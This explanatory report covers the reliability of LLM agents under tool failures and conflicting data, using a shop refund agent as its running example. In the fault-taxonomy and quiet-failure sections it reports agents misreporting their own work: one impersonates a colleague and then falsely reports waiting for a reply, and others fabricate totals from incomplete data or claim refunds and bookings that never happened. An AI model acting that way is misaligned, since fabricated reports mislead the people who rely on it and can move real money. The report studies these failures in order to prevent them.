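# Reliability of systems built on language models when data is missing or tools disagree

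## How an agent uses tools, and what it means for one to be reliable

A large language model is a program that continues a given text, and by itself it can only write. Developers have therefore connected models to tools, which are outside functions such as a search engine, a database query or a payment service, so that what the model writes can trigger actions in other systems. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool call, reading the result and choosing again, until it gives a final answer. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, enforces limits, checks results and keeps records. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the model and the harness together.

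Agents look most reliable on the happy path, where every tool works and all the needed information is present and consistent. Off that path, a tool call may time out, a result may be incomplete, a request may lack a needed fact, or two records may contradict each other. These problems are normal in systems that many people maintain, even without an attacker.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent has one tool each for reading orders, payments and shipments, and a fourth for issuing refunds. It can also write to the customer. This set-up resembles *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on customer service using a database of orders, functions that read and change it, and a written policy for the agent to follow.

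The harness first sends the model a text containing the refund policy, a description of each tool and its arguments, and the customer's message. The model replies with a structured request to read the orders of customer 4417. The model has no direct access to the database, so the harness runs the query, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. The model uses this longer text to produce its next request, for the payment record, and then one for the shipping record. Once the text contains everything required under the policy, the model requests the refund, giving an order number, an amount and a card. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation. The model then tells the customer that $72 is on its way, and the loop ends because this message contains no tool call.

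The agent sees the shop only through the growing text. If a result in that text is wrong, the agent can detect the error only from another part of the text or by making another call. Each step can fail in its own ways.

| Step | What may be missing | What may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | The order number, when the customer has bought two lamps | The purchase date the customer gives matches no order |
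| Order record | The whole record, if the query times out | The order total is $80, but the customer remembers paying $72 |
| Payment record | The original card, if the customer has since removed it | The charge was $72, against an order total of $80 |
| Shipping record | The delivery date, on which the refund deadline depends | The status is "in transit", though the customer has the lamp |
| Refund call | The confirmation, if the connection drops after the request went out | The payment service lists a refund, while the order is still marked "paid" |
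| Final message | A reference number for the refund | The message promises money that no record shows leaving the account |

The last row shows why testers check more than the agent's own account of its work. Anthropic separates the transcript, which is everything the agent wrote and read, from the outcome, which is the state of the database afterwards. An agent may say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. Yao and colleagues graded the outcome by comparing the final database with the one correct final database for each task, and they also checked that the replies contained the information the customer needed.

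The tools in *τ-bench* reject some mistakes and accept others. They return an error if the agent uses a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but they accept any number it enters for a flight's baggage allowance. A refund tool built the same way would reject an unknown card but accept a refund of $80 for a $72 purchase.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers had terms for such events long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that go back to a joint committee formed in 1980. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and is called active when it causes an error and dormant when it does not.

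In the refund example, suppose a nightly job at the shop stops copying discounts into the order records. Nobody needs those totals for weeks, so the fault stays dormant. Then the agent reads "$80" for an order that cost $72. The wrong amount in its text is an error. If the agent then reads the payment record and refunds $72, the error never reaches the customer. If it refunds $80, the service has failed. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system, and most methods for building a reliable system from unreliable parts work by stopping errors before they cause failures.

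The word "adjudged" matters too, because the cause people name depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. The database team will find the fault in the nightly job. The team that built the agent will treat the order tool as a component that delivered bad data, and will ask why nothing downstream compared two numbers. A system can also follow its specification exactly and still fail if the specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for, as when a refund policy has no rule for discounted orders.

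Faults can start inside the model as well as in the tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same three terms to agents and describes a logged run in a simulated software company. The agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner over the company chat. Every tool worked, but the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account, and the error was the belief that Alex had received the question. The failure came when the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

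Agents also differ from the systems for which engineers devised these terms. Wang and colleagues note that an undamaged record can still be false, because whether it is right depends on where it came from and what it means. A check for damaged data will pass the "$80". Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point also does not bring back money that has left the shop's account.

In older usage, reliability means only continuity of correct service. It is one part of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Papers on agents often use "reliability" to cover most of these properties. The wider sense is the useful one for the refund agent, because the shop cares both how often the customer gets the right refund and what the agent does when it cannot give one.

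After a partial failure, a system may enter what Avižienis and colleagues call a degraded mode, in which it still offers some of the services its users need, perhaps slowly or in a limited form. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can record the claim, tell the customer that the refund is pending and pass the case to a member of staff. It can also ask a question or stop. None of these actions completes the task, but a well-designed system has them ready. An agent that stops whenever it encounters something unusual does no harm, but it also fails to issue any refunds.

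### Loud and quiet faults

To reach a degraded mode, an agent first needs some sign of trouble in its text. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) sorts tool faults by whether they give such a sign. A loud fault gives the agent an error message, such as "service unavailable" from a payment lookup. The call may have timed out, the tool may have disappeared, or the tool may have rejected the call because one of its parameters was renamed. In a quiet fault, the call succeeds and the result has the right type and shape but the wrong content, as when a payment lookup returns $50 for a $72 charge. Kraishan created quiet faults by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an element from a list, or replacing a field.

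Tools can also return incomplete results without warning. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up revenue from a file. The tool returned half of the rows with no sign that any were missing, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows". The correct figure was $48,750. This is a fabrication, a final answer that asserts a wrong or unsupported value as fact. If the agent had replied that it could not obtain the data, that would have been an honest failure. Kaynar and colleagues argue that the people and programs that rely on the agent's answer can still recover from an honest failure because they know that something is missing, whereas a fabricated total looks to them like a correct one.

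Whether a fault is loud or quiet does not determine whether the agent's answer is honest or fabricated. An agent may receive a plain error message and still invent a value. It can also catch a quiet fault, but only if the value is implausible, such as a $7,200 refund for a lamp, or conflicts with something else the agent has read. A disagreement between two records is therefore often the only visible sign of a quiet fault, and an agent that reads only one record will not see the disagreement.

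### Success over many steps

Most published scores for agents are averages, meaning the share of tasks or attempts that succeeded. These tell the shop little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that you can't tell from an average whether an agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random, or whether a failure was a formatting slip or a deleted file. An average over short tasks can also be a misleading guide to how an agent will do on long ones.

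If a task has n steps and every step must be right, its chance of success is the chance that the first step is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. If each of these chances is p, the product is p^n. This formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. With p = 0.99, a six-step refund succeeds about 94 percent of the time and a 50-step task about 61 percent.

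*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task a model can finish with a given success rate s. The length is ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, it has an even chance of finishing 693. When accuracy is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can finish at the same success rate, so a gain that looks trivial on a test of single steps can matter a great deal.

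Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a continuous version. If an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that the task would take a human, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length, and the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord has since dropped the assumption of constant risk because the risk seems to fall as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish whether it does, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a constant 1 percent risk per step, and half are hard, with a constant 10 percent. The average risk at the first step is 5.5 percent. Among the runs that have not failed after 20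 steps, it is about 2.2 percent, because most of the hard ones have already failed.

Real agents also break the other two assumptions. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had annotators find the first mistake in 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. The agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, so they do sometimes recover. The errors were also not independent, because a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong.

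When failures cluster in the same sessions, a long task can succeed more often than p^n, the product of its step success rates, as *Grounded Scaling* (2026) states. Suppose 99 percent of all steps are correct, but the errors all fall in one session out of a hundred, which fails at every step. Then 99 percent of 50-step tasks succeed, whereas the formula gives 61 percent. Retries can also raise the success rate. Two independent tries at each step would lift the 61 percent above 99, but only if something signals that a second try is needed, and a quiet fault gives no such signal.

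Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *APIFlow-Bench*, where agents use services much like the shop's to complete chains of up to 20 subtasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the subtasks on their own, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35 percent of 20-subtask chains. It passed 72.7 percent of them. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. The rest plausibly comes from correlated success, since a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle what follows. So p^n is best used as a baseline that shows why small error rates matter in long tasks, and it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

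### Success over many attempts

Running the same task several times shows how consistently an agent succeeds at it, which a single pass over many tasks cannot. Two measures summarise these repeated runs. For one task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves task i with probability p_i on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k and pass^k is p_i^k. Each measure is averaged over all tasks to give a score for the whole test.

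Two agents can both succeed 75 percent of the time in different ways. Agent A solves the same three quarters of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while Agent B solves each task three times in four.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (k = 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| pass@4 | 0.75 | 0.996 |

For Agent B, pass^4 is 0.75^4, or about 0.32, although its pass@4 is close to 1. Agent A's pass^4 is the same as its success rate on a single attempt, since it either always succeeds or always fails on a given task. In the shop, Agent A might fail on every order that a customer paid for with two cards, and once the staff know this they can handle those orders themselves. Agent B may fail on any refund, and the staff can't tell beforehand which ones.

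Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that one must compute pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the overall success rate of 75 percent to the fourth power gives 0.32 for both agents and hides the difference that pass^k is meant to show. The true p_i are also unknown, so pass^k has to be estimated. With n runs of a task and c successes, the standard estimate is the number of ways to pick k runs from the successes divided by the number of ways to pick k runs from all n. For k = 4, six successes in eight runs give 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

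The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from code generation, where a program can try many candidate solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), calls it "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (2026). For example, a twenty-sided die that must land on one particular number has a pass@100 of 99.4 percent, though each roll has only a 5 percent chance of success. An agent handling a customer's refund does not get a hundred attempts, and a wrong refund moves real money. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for such cases. The best agents of that year solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks on average, but their pass^8 was about 25 percent.

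Those scores are now out of date, but other studies have adopted the measure. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that operate a computer, and sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. In *APIFlow-Bench*, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in five attempts differed by only seven points across 19 models, but the share it solved all five times differed by 44. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks, including refunds, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5 percent, with a pass^20 of 47.5, and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4 percent, with a pass^20 of 17.6. The two models were therefore nine points apart in their averages but thirty apart in pass^20. Even so, Kimi-K3 is not a pure Agent B, which would have a pass^20 of practically zero at that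 average. Like other real agents, it is dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

Pass^k has one large limitation as a measure of reliability when data is missing or tools disagree. The database functions in *τ-bench* are deterministic, and only the wording of the simulated customer and of the agent changes from run to run. A high score there shows that an agent repeats its success while the tools work, but not what it would do if the payment lookup timed out or the shipping record were a week old.

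### Three views

People who work on these systems disagree about how to make them reliable. Some focus on the software around the model. AWS's *Reliability* guidance for agent builders, for example, recommends building systems that recover automatically and keep working in part when a component fails. Others expect reliability to come from better models, which make fewer mistakes at each step and so, according to the arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, can complete much longer tasks. A third group, including Rabanser and colleagues, holds that reliability is separate from capability and that developers must measure and improve it in its own right.

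## The view that reliability comes from the software around the model

Many engineers regard a language model as one more unreliable component in a large system, where disks already wear out, networks lose messages, and one service can go down while everything that depends on it keeps running. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems* names independent failures and nondeterminism as the causes of the worst trouble in distributed systems, whose parts run on separate machines and exchange messages. An agent has both problems, since the payment service can fail while the order database works, and the same customer message can lead to different actions on different days. Engineers have long built dependable services from unreliable parts, so on this view they mostly need to apply what they already know.

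Sharma and Hegde take this argument furthest in *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*. They work at Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, and they maintain that most agent failures are "architecture failures" that arise when developers ask a model to do what ordinary software does better. Their agent had to cut waste in a fleet of servers where 86 percent of containers (isolated units of running software) used less than a fifth of the processing power they had requested. Several files could set conflicting values for the same setting, and the file that looked authoritative was often not the one in force. The team first wrote longer instructions, then divided the work among several agents, upgraded the models and added agents to review the others' work, but the same input still led to different plans.

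They report that reliability improved once the model did only the ambiguous work of finding out which file controlled each value. A conventional optimisation program then calculated the new settings, always giving the same answer for the same input, and compilers and validation scripts checked the resulting changes. The shop could divide the work of handling refunds in the same way. The model would work out from the customer's message which lamp arrived broken, and ordinary code would calculate the refund from the payment record.

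Sharma and Hegde give no success rates from before or after the change, so nobody outside Salesforce can judge how much it helped. Their design also leaves the model to choose between conflicting values. If the model picks the wrong file, the optimisation program will consistently calculate a wrong answer.

### The techniques, applied to one refund

If the agent asks for a payment record and no reply comes, a run with no time limit would hang, holding memory and connections that other customers' refunds need. A timeout is the longest the harness will wait. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, guidance from the cloud vendor AWS, recommends setting it according to how many healthy calls can acceptably time out. If the shop can accept 0.1 percent of healthy lookups timing out, it sets the limit at the time within which 99.9 percent of lookups finish. If the limit is too low, a slight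 slowdown makes many calls time out and repeat, and the extra traffic can turn the slowdown into an outage.

Many faults are brief or affect only some requests, so a second call often succeeds. The harness might wait one second before its second try, two before the third and four before the fourth, and then give up. Engineers call this exponential backoff. They also add a small random amount to each delay, called jitter, so that clients that failed together don't all retry at the same moment. AWS warns that retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a request passes through five services and each tries three times, a failing database at the bottom receives 3^5 = 243 times its normal load. AWS therefore generally prefers to retry at only one layer.

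Some failed requests are not worth retrying. If the agent asks for an order number that does not exist, the same request will normally fail again. But AWS notes that new data can take a while to reach every copy of a database, so an order that is "not found" now may turn up a moment later.

A second lookup does no harm, but a second refund costs the shop $72. Suppose the harness sends the refund request and the connection breaks before any confirmation comes back. The money may or may not have moved. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, from a company that sells payment services, describes this uncertainty as a classic problem of distributed systems. The remedy is to make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect:

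1. The harness creates a unique key, saves it, and sends it with the request to refund $72.
2. The payment service moves the money and saves its response under that key.
3. The connection breaks, and the harness receives nothing.
4. The harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The payment service finds the key and returns the saved response without moving any more money.

Finix's *Prevent Duplicate Refunds* (2023), a notice from another payment company to its customers, describes the same device for refunds and lists network interruptions and server problems as causes of duplicates. The protection has limits. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface saves failures as well as successes, so a retry after a server error returns the same error, whereas the newer version tries to finish the work. Keys in the older version may also be deleted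 after 24 hours, and the service then treats a repeat as a new request. An agent that resumes a stalled case after a weekend could therefore refund the lamp twice, unless the harness first checks the payment record for an earlier refund.

If the payment service is down for an hour, even well-spaced retries waste time and add load. A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a service after repeated failures. In the example code in *Circuit Breaker* (2014), the breaker starts out closed, letting calls through. After five timeouts in a row it opens, and every further call gets an immediate error without reaching the service. After a set interval, the breaker lets one trial call through. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again, and if it fails, the wait starts over. While the breaker is open, the shop can queue refunds. AWS has doubts about circuit breakers because they give a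 system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can slow recovery. It prefers to give each client a limited stock of retries, after which the client may retry only at a fixed slow rate.

A fallback gets the result another way, such as by reading orders from last night's copy when the live database is down, or by calling a second model when the first is unavailable. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show shipping speeds, which its web servers read from caches that stored recent results. If a cache failed, the servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The servers then overwhelmed the database, which took down the whole site and the fulfilment centres worldwide that used the same database. Without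 the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

AWS says fallbacks are unreliable because they rarely run. A bug in a fallback that runs once a year can go unnoticed for a year, and the fallback runs only when other things are already going wrong. If a team needs a fallback, AWS advises using it all the time. The shop would send a share of its ordinary refunds to the second model every day, so that staff know how it performs before they need it.

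Long tasks also need a way to recover from a crash. *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion piece in TechRadar by the chief technology officer of the software vendor Diagrid, argues for durable execution, in which the system saves its progress after each meaningful step. A ten-step workflow that fails at step nine can then resume there without repeating the first eight steps. In the refund example, a new process would load the saved order, payment and shipping records and go straight to the refund call. This still depends on idempotency, because if the crash comes after the money moves but before the harness saves the confirmation, the resumed run will send the refund again, and only the saved key prevents a double payment.

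Typed tool interfaces address bad requests from the model. The developer declares which arguments a tool accepts and what kind each must be, such as an order number in the shop's format, a positive dollar amount, or a card from the customer's profile. The harness checks each call against this declaration before running it. If the model entered "full price" as the amount, the harness would return the call with a message naming the bad argument, and the model could correct it.

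All these measures cost money, and no service is perfect, so a team also needs to decide how much failure it will accept. *Embracing Risk* describes how Google manages this for its own online services. The team sets a service-level objective, a target for the share of requests that succeed, and the remaining share is the error budget. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99 percent has a budget of 250 failures a day. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains, and when it runs out they stop and work on reliability. If the shop handles 20,000 refunds a quarter and aims for 99.5 percent, its budget is 100 failures. Once that budget is used up, the team changes the agent's instructions or tools only to make it more reliable.

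Some failures are also more serious than others. Google compares a contacts application that fails to show some profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger, and would take the whole service down to fix the privacy failure. Similarly, the shop would tolerate some late refunds but would stop the agent at once if it paid the wrong customers.

### The same request can take a different course

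AWS concedes that reliability for agents has dimensions "that traditional infrastructure patterns don't address", and it lists the randomness of a model's decisions first. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the software around it usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Developers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, hosted models don't always give the same output for the same input.

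Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Model providers process customers' requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is and affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times, and if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one. *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, a blog post about this work, describes a test in which the lab sent one request to a large model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. The outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

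The effect is larger when the model's output is less certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in probabilities close to 0 or 1, but significant variation in those between 0.2 and 0.8. Decisions on refunds that the policy plainly allows should therefore vary less than decisions on borderline ones. The effect can also build up over a long output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found it especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, because a small early difference can change the text that follows.

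Agents have a further source of variation, because the harness sends the whole text back to the model at every step and servers save work by reusing their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this reuse on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. With it on, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced different output from the recomputed run in 37.4 percent of tasks when the server stored its weights in 16 bits, and in 82.5 percent when it compressed them to 4 bits. There was no detectable net change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, where some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

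Providers could remove much of this variation if they accepted slower service. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program that runs models on servers. But fixing the random numbers in a model does not keep a database row fixed or stop a tool from timing out, as Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Their paper, a tutorial on where agent runs vary, advises anyone who wants to repeat a run to record everything that went into it, including what the tools returned. Iqbal works at Ejento AI, a company in the field.

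Most of the techniques still work despite this difference, since distributed systems were never fully predictable either. Retries may even work better, because the model's second attempt can improve on its first. Saved progress works as long as the harness stores the model's output and reuses it instead of generating it again. Idempotency is easier to break. If the model composes the retry itself, it may request $80 instead of the original $72, and Stripe's older interface then returns an error because the key belongs to the $72 request. If the new call has a new key, the customer gets two refunds. The harness should therefore create the key once for each case and resend the original request unchanged. Ordinary software tests are affected most, because a test that passes today may fail tomorrow even if the shop's code has not changed.

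### A wrong answer can arrive with a success code

Techniques that respond to errors don't work when a failure raises no error. For example, the nightly job stopped copying discounts without raising an error, so a $72 lamp appears in the order record at $80.

| Technique | What sets it off | What happens when the order tool returns $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply within the limit | The reply arrives on time |
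| Retry | An error or a timeout | The harness makes no second call, and a second call would return $80 again |
| Idempotency key | A repeat of the same request | The key prevents a second refund but not a first one of $80 |
| Circuit breaker | Several failures in a row | The call counts as a success and resets the count |
| Fallback | The main source is unavailable | The agent keeps using the main source |
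| Saved progress | A crash | The harness saves $80 and reloads it after the crash |
| Typed interface | An argument of the wrong kind | $80 is a valid amount |
| Error budget | A recorded failure | The refund counts as a success unless somebody finds the mistake |

Conventional software also has faults that go unnoticed, and this one began in a conventional program. A language model can add more because it can misread a request even when every record is correct, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones.

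Thoughtworks' *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* describes a case with both kinds of mistake. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, uses the case to promote its own method. A clinical reviewer was using a health-care platform that let insurance analysts ask questions in plain language. The reviewer asked for readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health programme for older people. The agent wrote a database query, which ran and returned a plausible number. But the number included patients in the government-run form of Medicare, omitted patients under newly added diagnosis codes, and covered a period that began a year too early. The reviewer caught all three mistakes, which the company's tests had missed because they checked only that the query ran and that the result looked reasonable.

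Thoughtworks blames the surrounding system rather than the model. The layer of definitions between the agent and the database held an outdated list of diagnosis codes and had no field that separated the two kinds of Medicare plan. These gaps explain two of the mistakes and support the engineers' view. No model could have filtered on a field that did not exist, although a careful model might have reported that the field was missing. Neither gap explains the wrong start date, which looks like a misreading of the request, and Thoughtworks' own list of safeguards treats date interpretation as a risk at the agent's level. The firm recommends testable requirements for each layer, each with an owner, and checks that run before the final answer. It does not report how many such mistakes these measures catch.

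### Nobody can write down every right answer

Programmers test conventional code against a specification that defines the correct output for each input. A refund policy is much less precise. It may not cover a lamp that works but hums, or a customer who wants to keep the lamp and get half the money back. Sharma and Hegde count an agent as successful only when objective checks confirm it, but their agent changes software configuration, and compilers and build tools can test such changes automatically.

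Few other teams have such tools. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known right answers, and compared versions on live users or relied on feedback. Agents that write code were among the few whose work could be checked quickly and automatically. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned of mistakes only later, through consequences such as financial losses or patients waiting longer for approval.

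Typed interfaces still work without a full specification because they depend only on the form of a call. Service-level objectives are harder to apply, since the error budget counts failures and somebody has to define a failure. For Google's web services, a request that returned an error is a good first definition. The shop would need people to check a random sample of refunds, and rare mistakes are hard to measure with a small sample. If staff check n refunds and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the agent meets a 99.5 percent target, they would have to check about 600 refunds and find no mistakes.

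### The provider can change the model

Most teams rent their models, so they have less control over upgrades than a shop that hosts its own order database. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may put a new version behind the same model name without telling anyone. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and it returns a "fingerprint" with each answer to help them track changes in its systems.

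The software that runs a model can also lower the quality of its output, even when the model itself is unchanged. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a bug report about vLLM, another widely used serving program, in which accuracy fell from roughly 78 to 60 percent because of how the cache interacted with recomputation. vLLM's maintainers closed the report without a systematic study. The paper also cites research in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. In the paper's own experiments, the command that erases the cache in the serving program llama.cpp returned a success code but left the cache in place.

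Timeouts and circuit breakers still protect the shop from a provider's outage. They don't protect it from a drop from 78 to 60 percent, because the worse answers arrive just as promptly and without an error. An error budget can reveal such a drop if people grade enough of the refunds, but the usual response to an exhausted budget is to freeze the shop's own releases, which doesn't undo the provider's release.

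Switching to another model might help, but models are harder to swap than copies of a database. Pan and colleagues found that teams had fitted their instructions, software and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model could break them, so one team kept old models running alongside the new ones. A team that wants a backup model must therefore maintain a second set of instructions and tests.

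### The model chooses what to do about an error

When a conventional program calls a payment service, a programmer has already written what the program will do if the call fails. In the basic agent loop, the harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the model's output determines the next step. That output may be another call, a search for the amount in another record, a question to the customer, or a false statement that the refund was made.

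AWS often prefers to let the calling system handle an error, but that works best when engineers know what the caller will do. When the caller is a model, its response isn't written in advance, so it is in effect an untested fallback, of the kind Amazon learned to distrust in 2001. Retries can also multiply. If the harness makes three attempts per call before it reports an error, and the model then calls the tool twice more, the payment service receives nine requests.

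A circuit breaker still works here, since an open breaker blocks every call to the service, however many calls the model attempts. A limit on retries also works if the harness counts the model's attempts together with its own. But neither can control the final message, because the model receives "circuit open" only as text and may still generate a reply telling the customer that $72 is on the way.

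The harness can take this decision away from the model. When the retries run out, ordinary code can end the run, send the customer a fixed message and hand the case to staff. This rule makes the degraded mode predictable, but it also rules out fixes the model might have found, such as getting the missing order number from an earlier message. The rule applies only to faults that the harness can detect. Only the model can catch the rest, and experiments are needed to measure how often models do so.

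### What teams with working agents do

The survey by Pan and colleagues is the best evidence on whether practitioners share the engineers' view. It ran from April to November 2025, and its authors include researchers at universities, IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Of the developers with deployed systems, 38 percent named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority, against 17 percent for compliance and 3 percent for governance. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams get reliability from the design of the whole system, not from advances in models or algorithms. Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training when the model was updated.

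But the designs they describe rely more on limiting the agent than on retries and circuit breakers. Sixteen of the 20 teams laid out the main steps in advance and let the agent work only within them. In the survey, 68 percent of systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47 percent ran fewer than five. One agent could read a company's live systems but not change them, and wrote bug reports for engineers to act on. Other agents tested their changes in an isolated copy first, or had only the permissions of the employee they served.

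The other main safeguard is human review. Of the 31 systems whose developers described how they evaluate results, 74 percent relied on human checks and 42 percent on fixed rules. Human checks make sense if wrong answers come with success codes, because a knowledgeable person can catch errors the software doesn't report, as the clinical reviewer did in the Thoughtworks case. Many of these teams have time for checking because two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that such agents still finished far sooner than people doing the same work. In the shop, though, staff who had to reopen the order and payment records for each refund would repeat much of the agent's work.

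The survey can't show that these methods caused the success. Pan and colleagues recruited teams with running systems, largely through professional networks and events, so they did not compare them with teams whose agents failed, which may have used the same methods. The evidence also depends on the models available at the time. The interviewed teams that named their models were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and a limit of ten steps may reflect those models' abilities as much as good engineering.

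## The view that better models will bring reliability with them

The tight limits that teams put on their agents in 2025 may reflect the weaknesses of that year's models more than those of agents in general. If long tasks fail because a single step goes wrong, and each generation of models gets fewer steps wrong, agents should become reliable without much special effort. Step limits, fixed plans and agents that review other agents would then be temporary ways to compensate for weak models, and teams could remove them.

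*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the most careful case for the first part of this view. It argues that models often fail at long tasks because they make mistakes while carrying out a plan, even when they know the plan and can reason about it. People who expect protective software to disappear are extending this argument to a prediction the paper does not make, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to support it.

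### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Setting p^n equal to the target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of the longest task, ln s / ln p. For an even chance of success and a p close to 1, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors makes the longest task ten times as long.

The formula also explains why progress can look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128, a model must raise its accuracy per step from 98.9 to 99.5 percent. Doubling again to 256 steps requires only 99.7 percent. A test of single steps therefore shows smaller and smaller gains while the length of task the model can finish keeps doubling.

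The shop from the earlier examples wants 99.5 percent of its six-step refunds to be right, which requires 99.92 percent accuracy per step. A model that errs once in 1,000 steps would get 99.4 percent of refunds right, just short of the target. A 50-step task would meet the same standard only if the model erred no more than about once in 10,000 steps.

### A test of carrying out a plan

At least one 2025 model reached that error rate on a very simple task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was in execution.

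They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first sum right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having every total right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones already had the knowledge the task required.

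Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of a model's earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but even their accuracy fell when it did.

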